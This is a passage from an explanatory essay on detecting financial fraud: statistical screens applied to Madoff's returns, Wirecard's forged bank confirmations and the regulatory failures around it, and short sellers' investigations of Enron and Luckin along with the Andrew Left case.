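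Madoff could also have traded options privately with banks, where they wouldn't appear in the exchange's figures, and he told the SEC that he did. So Markopolos's count could show only that Madoff wasn't hedging on the exchange. Ruling out private trades required asking the banks, which the SEC never did. In 2006, one of the exchange's vice presidents told Markopolos that several traders in S&P 100 options believed Madoff was a fraud.

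### The bias ratio

Options arguments take expertise, and they only work for managers who say what they are trading. Some tests need nothing but the list of returns. Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the investment firm Protégé Partners, invented one called the bias ratio, which compares small gains with small losses:

bias ratio = (number of returns from 0 to +1 standard deviation) ÷ (1 + number of returns from −1 standard deviation to just below 0)

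The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The idea is that investors care whether a return is above or below zero, but nothing in the market favors a gain of 0.2 percent over a loss of 0.2 percent. A manager who is making up returns, or estimating the value of something that rarely trades, may well prefer the gain.

Suppose a fund has monthly returns of 1, −1, 4, 1, −3, −1, 1, 4, −1, −3, 1 and 1 percent. The standard deviation is about 2.2, so the 4s and −3s fall outside the range. That leaves five small gains and three small losses, for a ratio of 5 ÷ (1 + 3) = 1.25. If the manager reports each 1 percent loss as a 0.5 percent gain, the standard deviation hardly changes, but there are now eight small gains and no small losses, so the ratio rises to 8.

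The returns that Markopolos gave the SEC also have a bias ratio of 8, because they contain 24 small gains and only two small losses. The S&P 500's ratio over the same period is just under 2. An ordinary cash fund never loses money but still has a low bias ratio, because its steady returns all lie more than one standard deviation above zero.

Riskdata calculated the ratio for 2,281 hedge funds that mostly traded shares. Most scored between 1 and 3, while Fairfield Sentry scored between 6 and 7 from August 2005. The company flagged 20 funds as suspicious, and six of them were Madoff's or his feeders'. Catching the same six by their Sharpe ratio required flagging 78 funds.

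This result is impressive, but Riskdata sells the software that calculates the ratio, and it published the study two months after Madoff confessed. Abdulali had described the ratio by 2006, so he didn't design it to fit the case, but Riskdata already knew the Madoff funds' scores when it decided which scores were suspicious. The six funds also represent only one fraud. If the other 14 flagged funds were honest, 70 percent of the flags were false positives, or honest funds marked as fraudulent. Riskdata's chief executive, Ingmar Adlerberg, treated a high score as a reason to "go further," according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*.

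### Most flagged funds are probably honest

In 2009 an industry newsletter called the returns of AIJ, a Japanese investment firm, "unnaturally stable." Three years later AIJ was at the center of a scandal that drew comparisons with Madoff, according to Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012). Cases like these are not enough to show that smooth returns are a good test for fraud, because they include only funds that people already suspect. Judging the test also requires counting how many other funds have smooth returns.

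Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, searched the returns of 8,770 hedge funds from 1994 to 2008 for suspicious patterns. The SEC or investors had brought cases against 195 of these funds, as Luce (2019) reports in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) describes the patterns Bollen and Pool looked for. Some funds had surprisingly few small losses, or returns that moved too smoothly from month to month. Others reported losses more slowly than gains, or had returns unrelated to any common investment style. Others had figures that looked made up, with too many zeros or repeated numbers.

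*A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry* (Bollen and Krepely, 2006) describes a case of slow reporting of losses at National Australia Bank, where currency traders entered false trades to hide their losses. In October 2002 the traders made nearly A$9 million but reported less than A$1 million, using the rest to erase an earlier overstatement. This kind of smoothing leaves traces in the monthly figures, but much of it cancels out over longer periods.

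Funds accused of misreporting did trigger these flags more often. For example, 51 percent of them had returns unrelated to any common style, compared with 23 percent of funds that nobody had accused. That sounds useful, but the base rate, or the share of funds that are fraudulent before anyone applies a test, is low:

- Of the 8,575 funds that nobody had accused, 23 percent triggered the flag, or about 1,972 funds.
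- Of the 195 accused funds, at most 51 percent triggered it because of misreporting, or about 99 funds. The true number is lower, because some of the 195 had broken other rules.
- So at most 99 of roughly 2,071 flagged funds, or 4.8 percent, had faced accusations of misreporting.

At most 2.2 percent of all the funds were known misreporters. Among the flagged funds, the share was roughly double, but there were still about 20 other funds for every accused one. Bollen points out that some of those others may be frauds that nobody has caught. If only one fraud in five ever led to a case, there were really 975 frauds. If the flag caught 51 percent of them, about 1,570 of the 2,071 flagged funds, or roughly three in four, would still be honest.

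Combining the flags works better. In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, Bilney (2013) reports that almost half of the funds accused of misreporting had a higher combined score than 90 percent of the funds that nobody had accused. But a tenth of the 8,575 unaccused funds is about 858, so unaccused funds with high scores still outnumber accused ones by about nine to one. How an investor combines the flags also matters. Bollen and Pool's flag for too few losses marks a fund when an honest fund would have had less than a 10 percent chance of so few. If an investor used ten unrelated flags with that cutoff and rejected every fund marked by at least one, she would reject about 65 percent of honest funds.

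The flags also miss many frauds. In simulations, Bollen and Krepely's test for slow reporting of losses caught 80 percent of the funds that smoothed their returns when it had ten years of data, but only 33 percent with three years. They wrote that such tests should help regulators choose which funds to examine more closely, but should not be treated as tests for fraud.

This is a reasonable way to use a weak test if the next step takes little work. The SEC would be overwhelmed if it had to fully examine 2,071 funds, but it could send a letter to each fund's custodian. After Madoff, the SEC did start screening hedge fund returns. It looked for performance that didn't fit a fund's strategy, and its enforcement director said it was focusing on funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3 percent, according to Vedder Price's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Shift to More Proactive Approach*.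 Looking for funds that beat the market wouldn't have flagged Madoff in the 1990s, because he reported lower returns than the S&P 500 from 1993 to 1999.

### Ponzi scheme or front-running

Even someone sure that Madoff was lying about his strategy couldn't tell from his returns what he was really doing. Markopolos listed three possibilities in the notes he gave the SEC. Madoff might be extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns might be real but come from something other than his stated strategy, or the whole fund might be a Ponzi scheme. "I have no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions," he wrote. Eight years later he told Congress that he had proved mathematically, in less than four hours, that Madoff was a fraud. The notes seem closer than the testimony to what the numbers could support at the time.

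The main alternative to a Ponzi scheme was front-running, and Markopolos estimated how much it could earn. He used an options formula, because seeing a customer's order early is like having a free option to buy the shares at the old price. He valued that option at about 3 cents a share with one minute's notice and 12 cents with fifteen. Given how much money he thought Madoff had, front-running could have returned 30 to 60 percent a year, far more than Madoff was reporting, so the track record was consistent with either crime.

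Madoff's eagerness for new money changed Markopolos's mind. On a trip to Europe in 2002, Markopolos met 14 private banks and funds that invested in hedge funds. Each boasted that Madoff was closed to new investors but would make an exception for them. A Ponzi scheme always needs new money, but a front-runner should turn it away, because he can only steal so much from his customers' orders. A larger fund would spread the profits more thinly and make him easier to catch. As Markopolos's team found more money invested with Madoff, front-running became harder to believe, since Madoff's brokerage customers would surely have noticed it on that scale.

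### What a better forger would have done

Madoff reported returns that were much too smooth to avoid these tests. In the 87 months Markopolos studied, Madoff's four smallest gains added up to less than half a percentage point. If he had reported them as losses of the same size, his bias ratio would have fallen from 8 to about 3, and his clients' total gain over seven years would have been about a point lower. Bilney warns that dishonest managers may change their methods once they know about the flags.

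Adding convincing noise to fabricated data takes some care. Colleagues of the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön found identical noise in his graphs of supposedly different experiments. But a fund manager can easily get realistic noise from the market. Madoff could have used actual share and option prices to calculate what a split-strike conversion would have earned each month, and reported that. His reported returns would then have fitted his strategy perfectly.

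More realistic returns would have made Madoff's fund less appealing. The simulated strategy had bad months, and with realistic option prices it earned much less than he was promising. Investors wanted Madoff because he seemed to offer good returns with almost no risk, and they might have left if he had offered ordinary ones. Bilney thinks many of the flags will remain useful because they detect the things that managers have an incentive to fake. A fraud with modest, bumpy returns would probably attract less money, but an analyst like Markopolos would find very little suspicious in them.

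## Wirecard: forged bank confirmations and action against the critics

Wirecard, a German payments company, said that banks in Asia were holding €1.9 billion for it. The sum was plausible for a firm of its size, so the way to check the claim was to ask the banks. Wirecard's auditor, the accounting firm EY, did not get a reliable answer from them until June 2020.

Wirecard, based in a suburb of Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, then an index of 30 of Germany's largest listed companies. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review by the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, of how German regulators had supervised the company. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later.

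### Profits that stayed with a trustee

A shop that takes cards needs an acquirer, a firm that collects each payment from the customer's bank through the card network and passes it on to the shop, minus a fee. Acquirers need licenses, and Wirecard did not have them everywhere. Wirecard said that where it had no license, it sent merchants to local partner companies, which handled the payments and owed it a commission, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. Most of the supposed business went through Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and Payeasy in the Philippines, according to *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, November 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that business with just three companies had produced about half of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

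Wirecard said much of this money stayed in escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security in case merchants failed to deliver and their customers wanted refunds. Real acquirers do keep such reserves, but the arrangement also allowed Wirecard to report large profits and cash balances without the money passing through its own bank accounts.

### What EY accepted as proof

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2014 to 2018 but refused to approve those for 2019, according to Antenne Bayern's *Wirecard-Skandal*. For most of that time the trustee was a small firm in Singapore, and the cash was supposedly at OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. The day after the insolvency, the *Financial Times* reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked OCBC directly about the money and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

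Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), a statement defending the company's revenue, lists similar evidence: contracts, statements of account, invoices, annual financial statements, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, but no confirmation from a bank.

The trustee's letters were weak evidence that the money existed, because the trustee worked for Wirecard and its partners and didn't hold the cash itself. The letters looked independent because the trustee was a separate company with its own letterhead and a duty to look after the money. But a company that invents an account can also find a trustee willing to vouch for it. In 2025 a Singapore court convicted the trustee firm's director of falsifying letters about the balances.

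EY could probably have settled the matter by contacting OCBC at an address EY had looked up itself. The bank might have needed the trustee's permission to reply, because the account was supposedly in the trustee's name. But an honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse, and EY could have withheld its audit approval until the trustee agreed.

In late 2019 Wirecard changed its trustee to a lawyer in Manila, and the money was now supposedly at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). This time the paperwork appeared to come from the banks. After it turned out to be false, BDO said that one of its employees had fabricated a certificate, and BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents. Someone in the Wirecard fraud seems to have had help inside both banks, whereas Wasendorf had needed only a rented mailbox to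 deceive Peregrine's auditor.

EY called the case "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" and argued that even extended audit procedures may not uncover collusion. This defense is reasonable for its work on the Manila documents but weak for the Singapore years, when the simplest check was still available. A special investigator for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had failed to follow up on signs of fraud and had relied on executives' oral assurances about important questions.

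Schirp & Partner, a law firm that represents investors and therefore has an interest in blaming EY, also objects to how the accounts presented the money. It argues that cash held by a trustee as security belonged under "other assets", even if every document was genuine. Wirecard's total assets would have been the same, but investors would have seen that it had much less money to spend.

### The insiders and the *Financial Times*

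Dan McCrum, a *Financial Times* reporter, had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Some of his best evidence came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, who in 2018 had looked into colleagues' reports of faked contracts. By Gill's own account, the company then forced him out. He kept copies of internal documents, and his mother contacted journalists.

The newspaper's articles on Singapore began on January 30, 2019. They alleged that staff there had inflated revenue, backdated contracts and made circular entries, according to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020). The reporters also contacted 34 supposed customers whose payments had gone through one of the partners, which an auditor with a customer list could also have done. Some seemed to no longer exist.

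Wirecard denied wrongdoing. In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* published more internal documents, Wirecard's supervisory board (roughly like an American board of directors) hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

### What KPMG could not verify

KPMG worked on the case for almost six months and interviewed Wirecard's business partners in Dubai and the Philippines. To check the partner business from 2016 to 2018, it wanted the transaction data, the contracts between the partners and their merchants, and bank statements and confirmations for the escrow accounts. When it reported in April 2020, it had none of these. Wirecard had no database of its own for at least 2016 and 2017, and the partners had not cooperated, though two had recently said they were willing to provide some data.

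Wirecard supplied transaction data for December 2019, when it was already processing the partners' payments on its own platform. KPMG agreed to look at the data but warned that one month could not support any conclusion about 2016 to 2018, or even about the rest of 2019. An annex to KPMG's report contains management's representation letter on the escrow accounts, a written assurance from the people under investigation.

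On April 22, before the report was finished, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of balance sheet manipulation. On April 28, with the report in hand, Wirecard (2020) said much the same. But KPMG had also written that it was "not sufficiently able to forensically trace" the transactions, according to the NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. These statements are consistent, because an investigator cannot find forgeries in bank records it never receives.

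KPMG concluded that it couldn't tell whether the revenue was real or fake. Wirecard's shares fell 26 percent in response, as Busvine (2020) reported for Reuters in *Wirecard shares crash 26% after critical KPMG audit*. A few days later, Wirecard argued that the revenue had still passed the standard of an ordinary annual audit. This offered limited reassurance because in its ordinary audits EY had accepted the trustee's word instead of a bank's.

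### The banks answer

EY had not yet decided whether to approve the 2019 accounts when BDO and BPI told it in June 2020 that the documents confirming the balances were fake. On June 18, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets, and its shares fell more than 60 percent in a day. Both banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a client. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

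Markus Braun, the chief executive, resigned on June 19. On June 22 the company admitted that the money probably did not exist. Wirecard had survived five years of published doubts from reporters about its accounts, but it collapsed about a week after the banks gave EY a clear answer.

### BaFin and the critics

On February 18, 2019, less than three weeks after the first Singapore article, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls. BaFin had never before imposed such a ban for a single company. It said that Wirecard was important to the economy and that further sharp falls in its share price could damage confidence in the wider market. Munich prosecutors had also passed on to BaFin Wirecard's claim that people were trying to extort money from the company by threatening more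 bad press.

In April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. It suspected that the short sellers had known about the articles in advance. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

The suspicion had some basis, because traders do sometimes spread false rumors about companies they have bet against. But a short seller may also have advance notice of an article that is true. BaFin acted against the critics before anyone had established whether they were right, and investors could easily take the ban as a sign that the regulator trusted Wirecard. The SEC's examinations had similarly reassured some of Madoff's investors.

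BaFin also looked at the accounts, though indirectly. Under the German system at the time, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined companies' accounts first, and BaFin could take over only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. ESMA considered this the right decision but found that both bodies should have extended the examination to the partner business well before October 2019, because the press had been making serious allegations about it since early that year.

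ESMA's reviewers found other failures that resemble the SEC's with Madoff. FREP did not select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination, despite critical reports in the international press. BaFin's accounting team missed relevant articles, including some that had caused large falls in the share price, and did not always hear promptly about complaints. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept BaFin and FREP from sharing information, and they disagreed about who was responsible for what when there were signs of fraud. The reviewers judged that both had enough skilled staff, so a shortage does not explain these failures.

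The reviewers also found that members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and that BaFin did not know what shares its employees owned. They saw a heightened risk of political influence because BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, but they found no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered. ESMA limited its review to the supervision of financial reporting, so it did not assess the short-selling ban, which it had endorsed in 2019.

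BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021. A law passed later that year ended FREP's role and, from 2022, made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts. It gave BaFin stronger powers to demand information and search premises, and restricted share trading by its staff. The law also required listed companies to change auditors at least every ten years and increased auditors' liability for bad work.

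### Where the cases stand in late 2026

A Munich criminal court has been trying Braun and two other former managers since December 2022. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their accomplices invented revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, causing €3 billion in damage. The court has not yet reached a verdict. On December 3, 2026, the 298th day of the trial, the presiding judge discussed a timetable that would bring one on January 14, 2027, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*.

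Nobody at the trial disputes that there was an enormous fraud. The judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances, and in 2022 a civil court in Munich declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the prosecution's case and called the company's figures "synthetic fictions." He may get a lighter sentence for cooperating, so his testimony against Braun needs support from other evidence.

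Braun says that he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that the sales chief Jan Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. He had invested most of his fortune in Wirecard shares, and says he wouldn't have done so if he had known the business was fake. This is only weak evidence for him, because a chief executive who knew about the fraud would also have had reason to keep his shares, since selling them would have alarmed investors.

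The judges have made clear that they don't believe Braun. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that extensive investigation had found no sign of either a real partner business or embezzlement, and the court called Braun's theory speculation, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The insolvency administrator has found no trace of the money, which recent German reports put at €1.7 billion. But no document has emerged that proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt. The chat histories on his phone were missing when he handed it to prosecutors in 2020. The third defendant, Wirecard's former chief accountant, also denies taking part.

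Braun's guilt may depend on whether the money was stolen or never existed. EY was mistaken either way, because the cash was not in the escrow accounts and the banks could have told EY so.

Marsalek has been in hiding since June 2020, when he flew from Austria to Belarus. Investigative journalists have since traced him to Moscow. British prosecutors said he directed a group of Bulgarians who spied for Russia. A London court convicted the Bulgarians in 2025, but Marsalek has not stood trial.

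Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies and other public-interest firms as new audit clients. Investors are also seeking damages from EY, which can afford to pay, while Braun and his colleagues probably can't. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that investors could not pursue these claims through a model case, a procedure that decides common questions for many investors at once. The procedure covers false information given to the market, and Wirecard, not EY, published the accounts, Antenne Bayern reports. The court did not decide whether EY did its job properly. Investors can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers plan to resume suspended lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

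## Short sellers: critics paid to find fraud

EY stood to lose a client if it found fraud at Wirecard, and the SEC's examiners would have fallen behind on their other work if they had spent longer on Madoff. Short sellers, by contrast, have a financial reason to look for fraud and publicize it. They can also make money by alleging a fraud that doesn't exist.

### How a short sale works

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and an investor thinks they are worth $20. She borrows 100 shares through her broker and sells them for $5,000. Until she returns 100 shares to the lender, she pays a fee, say $150 a year. Her result after one year depends on what it costs to buy the shares back:

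| Share price | Cost of buying 100 shares | Profit or loss after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | +$4,850 |
| $20 | $2,000 | +$2,850 |
| $50 | $5,000 | −$150 |
| $100 | $10,000 | −$5,150 |
| $200 | $20,000 | −$15,150 |

She can't make more than the $5,000 she received, but her loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

She can also lose money by being right too early. Her broker holds collateral against the shares she owes and demands more as the price rises. If the price reaches $80 and she has no more cash, the broker will close her position at a loss of about $3,000, even if the company later turns out to be worthless. Anyone who shorted Wirecard in February 2016, after an anonymous report accused it of fraud, would have seen the shares roughly quadruple by September 2018.

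A rising share price can force short sellers to take losses even when the company isn't a fraud. In January 2021, small investors drove shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, from under $20 to a peak of $483. The rise forced Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research, and several hedge funds to close their short positions at a steep loss, according to Saleem (2024) in *GameStop Short-Seller*.

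An auditor collects a fee whether or not the client is honest, and may lose it by refusing to approve the accounts. A short seller pays for her own research and makes money only if the share price falls. She has no right to see the company's ledgers, so she must use public documents or gather evidence herself.

### Jim Chanos reads Enron's annual report

Jim Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, a New York firm that specialized in short selling and had seven investment professionals. None of them was an accountant, and none had dealt with Enron. In testimony for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002), Chanos explained how they came to bet against the company.

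In October 2000 a friend pointed Chanos to an article by Jonathan Weil in a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. It described how Enron and other energy traders used a form of mark-to-market accounting for long-term contracts. This method records a contract at its estimated current value, so expected future profit counts as income immediately. If Enron signed a twenty-year contract that it valued at $100 million, it could report that amount as profit that year. Chanos had seen other companies use similar methods. When their assumptions proved too optimistic, they had to reverse the earlier profits, and they often hid the damage by signing bigger deals.

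Kynikos then read Enron's 1999 annual report and found that the company had earned only 7 percent before taxes on its capital, the money that lenders and shareholders had put into it. Chanos thought those investors would expect about 9 percent a year for taking the risk. By his estimate, Enron was losing money in economic terms while reporting profits.

This test is hard to cheat. Optimistic assumptions raise a company's reported return, so if Enron could show only 7 percent while using them, its real return was probably lower. Profits that a company has recorded but not collected also add to its capital on paper, which lowers its return in later years. Chanos began shorting Enron in November 2000.

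He was also troubled by footnotes about "related party transactions," which were deals between Enron and entities run by one of its executives. These entities seemed to exist in order to trade with Enron. Kynikos's staff read the notes "over and over again" but couldn't work out how the deals affected Enron's finances.

Congressional investigators later had the internal records that Kynikos lacked. The executive was Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. Some of his partnerships used special purpose entities, which are separate legal entities set up for a narrow purpose. These supposedly protected Enron against losses on its investments. But the committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, said that one group of these entities held only Enron shares, which Enron had contributed. He said this overstated Enron's earnings by more than $1 billion over three years.

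Chanos noticed other warning signs. Enron's senior executives were selling their shares. The company also told analysts that its new business of trading internet capacity could be worth $20 to $30 a share, while telecommunications stocks were collapsing because the industry had far too much capacity. Kynikos was already shorting some of those stocks.

In early 2001 Chanos invited Wall Street analysts to his office to discuss Enron. Many conceded that there was no way to analyze the company and called it a "trust me" story. One said Enron's profits came out of a "black box," but he had no reason to argue as long as they kept coming. Chanos thought most of these analysts were compromised by the fees Enron paid their employers. He increased his bet against the company when its chief executive, Jeff Skilling, suddenly resigned in August. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

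Chanos never proved fraud and didn't need to, because a short seller can make money from a company with overstated earnings, a flawed business plan or outright fraud without knowing which one she has found. He told the committee that he looks for all three, and his written statement gave Enron as an example of overstated earnings.

Enron is also one of Chanos's successes, and he said little about bets that went wrong. A return below the cost of capital is common among honest companies, so on its own it is weak evidence of fraud. Chanos deserves more credit for treating footnotes he couldn't understand as a reason for suspicion. The SEC could have demanded an explanation, but according to Tauzin it did not meaningfully review Enron's disclosures from 1997 through 2001.

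### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

The Chinese chain Luckin Coffee listed in New York in May 2019. That November it reported much better sales, and its share price rose more than 160 percent in just over two months. On January 31, 2020, Muddy Waters, an American short-selling firm, posted an anonymous 89-page report that called Luckin a fraud. In the post, reproduced in The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020), Muddy Waters called the report credible and disclosed that it had shorted the shares. Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, has declined to say who wrote the report, according to The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020).

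The report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), describes how its authors sent 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers to film Luckin's stores from opening to closing. They wanted to know how many items an average store sold each day:

- The workers successfully filmed 981 days of trading, spread over 620 stores. They counted an average of 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 on weekends.
- Some stores close for part of the weekend, so an average week has 5 weekdays and 1.79 weekend days of trading. This gives (251.2 × 5 + 199.4 × 1.79) ÷ 7, or about 230 orders a day.
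- The authors collected 25,843 customer receipts, which led them to estimate 1.14 items per order. The average store was therefore selling about 263 items a day.

Luckin had reported selling 444 items per store per day in the third quarter, and its forecast for the fourth implied 483 to 506. The report concluded that Luckin had inflated these numbers by at least 69 percent in the third quarter and 88 percent in the fourth. It also used the receipts to argue that Luckin was overstating its average price by at least 12.3 percent.

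Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if daily orders typically varied by 200 from one store to another, the sampling error in the average would be less than ten orders. A biased sample is a bigger worry, because the report excludes 851 store-days, nearly half the total, on which staff asked the workers to leave, equipment failed or the video had a gap of more than ten minutes. But the excluded days came from a similar mix of cities and locations. The sample also contained more long-established stores than the chain as a whole, which, if anything, probably raised Luckin's average.

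The third-quarter estimate is weaker because the workers filmed only in the fourth quarter. The 69 percent figure compares Luckin's claim for the third quarter with customers counted in the fourth. If real sales had fallen in between, Luckin would have inflated its third-quarter figure by less than 69 percent.

The report also compared Luckin's advertising costs with data from a firm that tracks advertising, and concluded that Luckin had overstated them by more than 150 percent in the third quarter. Its authors suspected that Luckin exaggerated these costs because it was sending money out as advertising and bringing it back as sales.

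They suggested an easy check for anyone with more access. Each store had eight security cameras, so an auditor could pick days at random, ask Luckin for the video and compare it with the recorded orders. Luckin would supply the video, but forging many days of footage at short notice would be much harder than changing a number in a ledger.

Luckin called the report groundless and malicious. Left's firm, Citron, defended the company (Ding, 2020, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*). The shares fell by as much as 10.7 percent on the day of the post, but they closed at $31.35 on February 3, still far above their initial offering price of $17 (Yicai Global, *Luckin Coffee Denies Fraud But Shares Slide Further Amid Short Selling*). Most investors either didn't believe the report or weren't sure what to make of it.

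In April, Luckin admitted that it had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales over three quarters, roughly the total sales it had forecast for the fourth quarter. Its shares lost about 75% of their value in a day.

American regulators could not have done much checking of their own. The Wire China reports that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had access to accounting documents in China at the time. Counting customers doesn't require a regulator's powers, but hiring 1,510 people to do it is expensive, and few overseers other than short sellers would have had both the money and a reason to spend it.

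### How often short sellers are right

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, tested whether short sellers can generally spot false accounts. They studied several hundred companies that the SEC had acted against for misreporting, and measured how much more of each company's stock investors had sold short than would be expected for a company with similar characteristics, such as size and recent returns. This abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more in more serious cases. Misconduct also came to light sooner at companies with more short selling.

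Short sellers evidently knew something, but these results don't make short interest a good test for fraud. All the companies in the sample had been caught, and investors short many honest companies because they think the shares are overpriced. It is also hard to tell whether short sellers speed up discovery or just choose frauds that were about to collapse.

An SEC experiment offers better evidence about cause and effect. From 2005 to 2007, the agency lifted certain restrictions on short selling for a third of the companies in a large share index, chosen more or less arbitrarily. Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that these companies manipulated their earnings less during the experiment, then returned to earlier levels when it ended. They were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had started before it. But researchers have used this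 experiment to test so many outcomes that some would have found effects by chance. Heath and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, warned that many of the published results may be false.

*Short and Distort* (2020), by Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts, found evidence of abuse. It examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks published on mid-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then rebound sharply, and unusual options trading suggested that someone was profiting from the fall. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack. He also compared writing styles and found signs that authors who had lost credibility came back under new names.

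A rebound doesn't prove that an allegation was false, since Wirecard's shares recovered after several accurate ones. But accurate allegations seem unlikely to explain rebounds after so many attacks, and the options trading points toward manipulation. Pseudonyms make manipulation easier because the author has no reputation to lose. The Luckin report was also anonymous, but Block risked his own reputation by endorsing it.

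### Andrew Left and the price of being believed

A short seller who keeps her position until the truth comes out makes money by being right, but one who closes it an hour after publishing only has to convince other investors. US prosecutors focused on this difference when they charged Andrew Left with fraud in 2024.

On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 counts and acquitted him on four. Prosecutors said he had made at least $21 million from 2018 to 2023 by publishing opinions about companies and then quickly trading against those opinions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, he placed orders in advance to close his positions and bought cheap options that expired within days of his posts.

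In one of the clearest examples, Left bet in November 2018 that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia would rise. He bought call options, then tweeted that Citron was buying and that the shares, then trading at about $144, would reach $165 before $120. He sold in less than two hours, with the price around $150, and made at least $960,000, according to *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. The price was back at $144 the next day. In another case, prosecutors said he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible," implied that he had no position and made $700,000 from a short sale that day.

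Prosecutors argued that Left had told half-truths by publishing recommendations while hiding his plan to trade against them. His disclaimer said that he might trade at any time, and they argued that he should have written that he would. The case did not depend on his research being wrong. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticized.

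Left testified that he had never made a comment about a company that he didn't believe, and that no law sets how long he must hold a position afterward. In 2025 he had petitioned the SEC to specify how long an investor must wait, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Honest short sellers may well want to close their positions quickly, given borrowing fees and the risk of unlimited loss. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicted that the verdict would "scare them into silence," according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026).

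Zhang's concern is reasonable, but short sellers can reduce the risk by being candid. Muddy Waters now tells readers it intends to close a substantial majority of its short positions, "possibly all," as soon as it publishes, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Readers can then discount the report accordingly, and the disclosure doesn't weaken its evidence. Block still thinks the judge's jury instructions were wrong, because they borrowed a rule meant for companies that sell shares to the public.

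The verdict may be overturned. Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled out an outdated form, which included a charge the court had dismissed before the trial. As of late August 2026, Left planned to appeal after his sentencing, scheduled for August 31.

### Lawsuits, bans and disclosure

Companies often fight back against short sellers, as Wirecard did with help from BaFin's ban and criminal complaint. *Go Down Fighting* (Lamont, 2012) studied roughly 270 American companies that had threatened short sellers, sued them, asked the authorities to investigate them or tried to make their shares hard to borrow. Over the next year, these companies' shares trailed comparable ones by about 2 percent a month, or more than 20 percent in total. On average, the short sellers were right that the shares were overpriced, though many of the companies were probably bad investments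 rather than frauds.

The Left verdict gives such companies another way to fight their critics. Fenwick says the verdict may help them when they can't easily show that a report is false, and advises them to watch for suspicious trading and save evidence. This advice is sensible for a victim of manipulation, but it would be equally useful to a fraudulent company that wants its critics prosecuted.

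Regulators sometimes ban short selling to calm a falling market. The SEC did so for nearly 1,000 financial stocks in September 2008. In *Shackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013) found that short selling of the largest of these stocks fell by about 77 percent, but that the ban didn't seem to support their prices and made most of them harder to trade.

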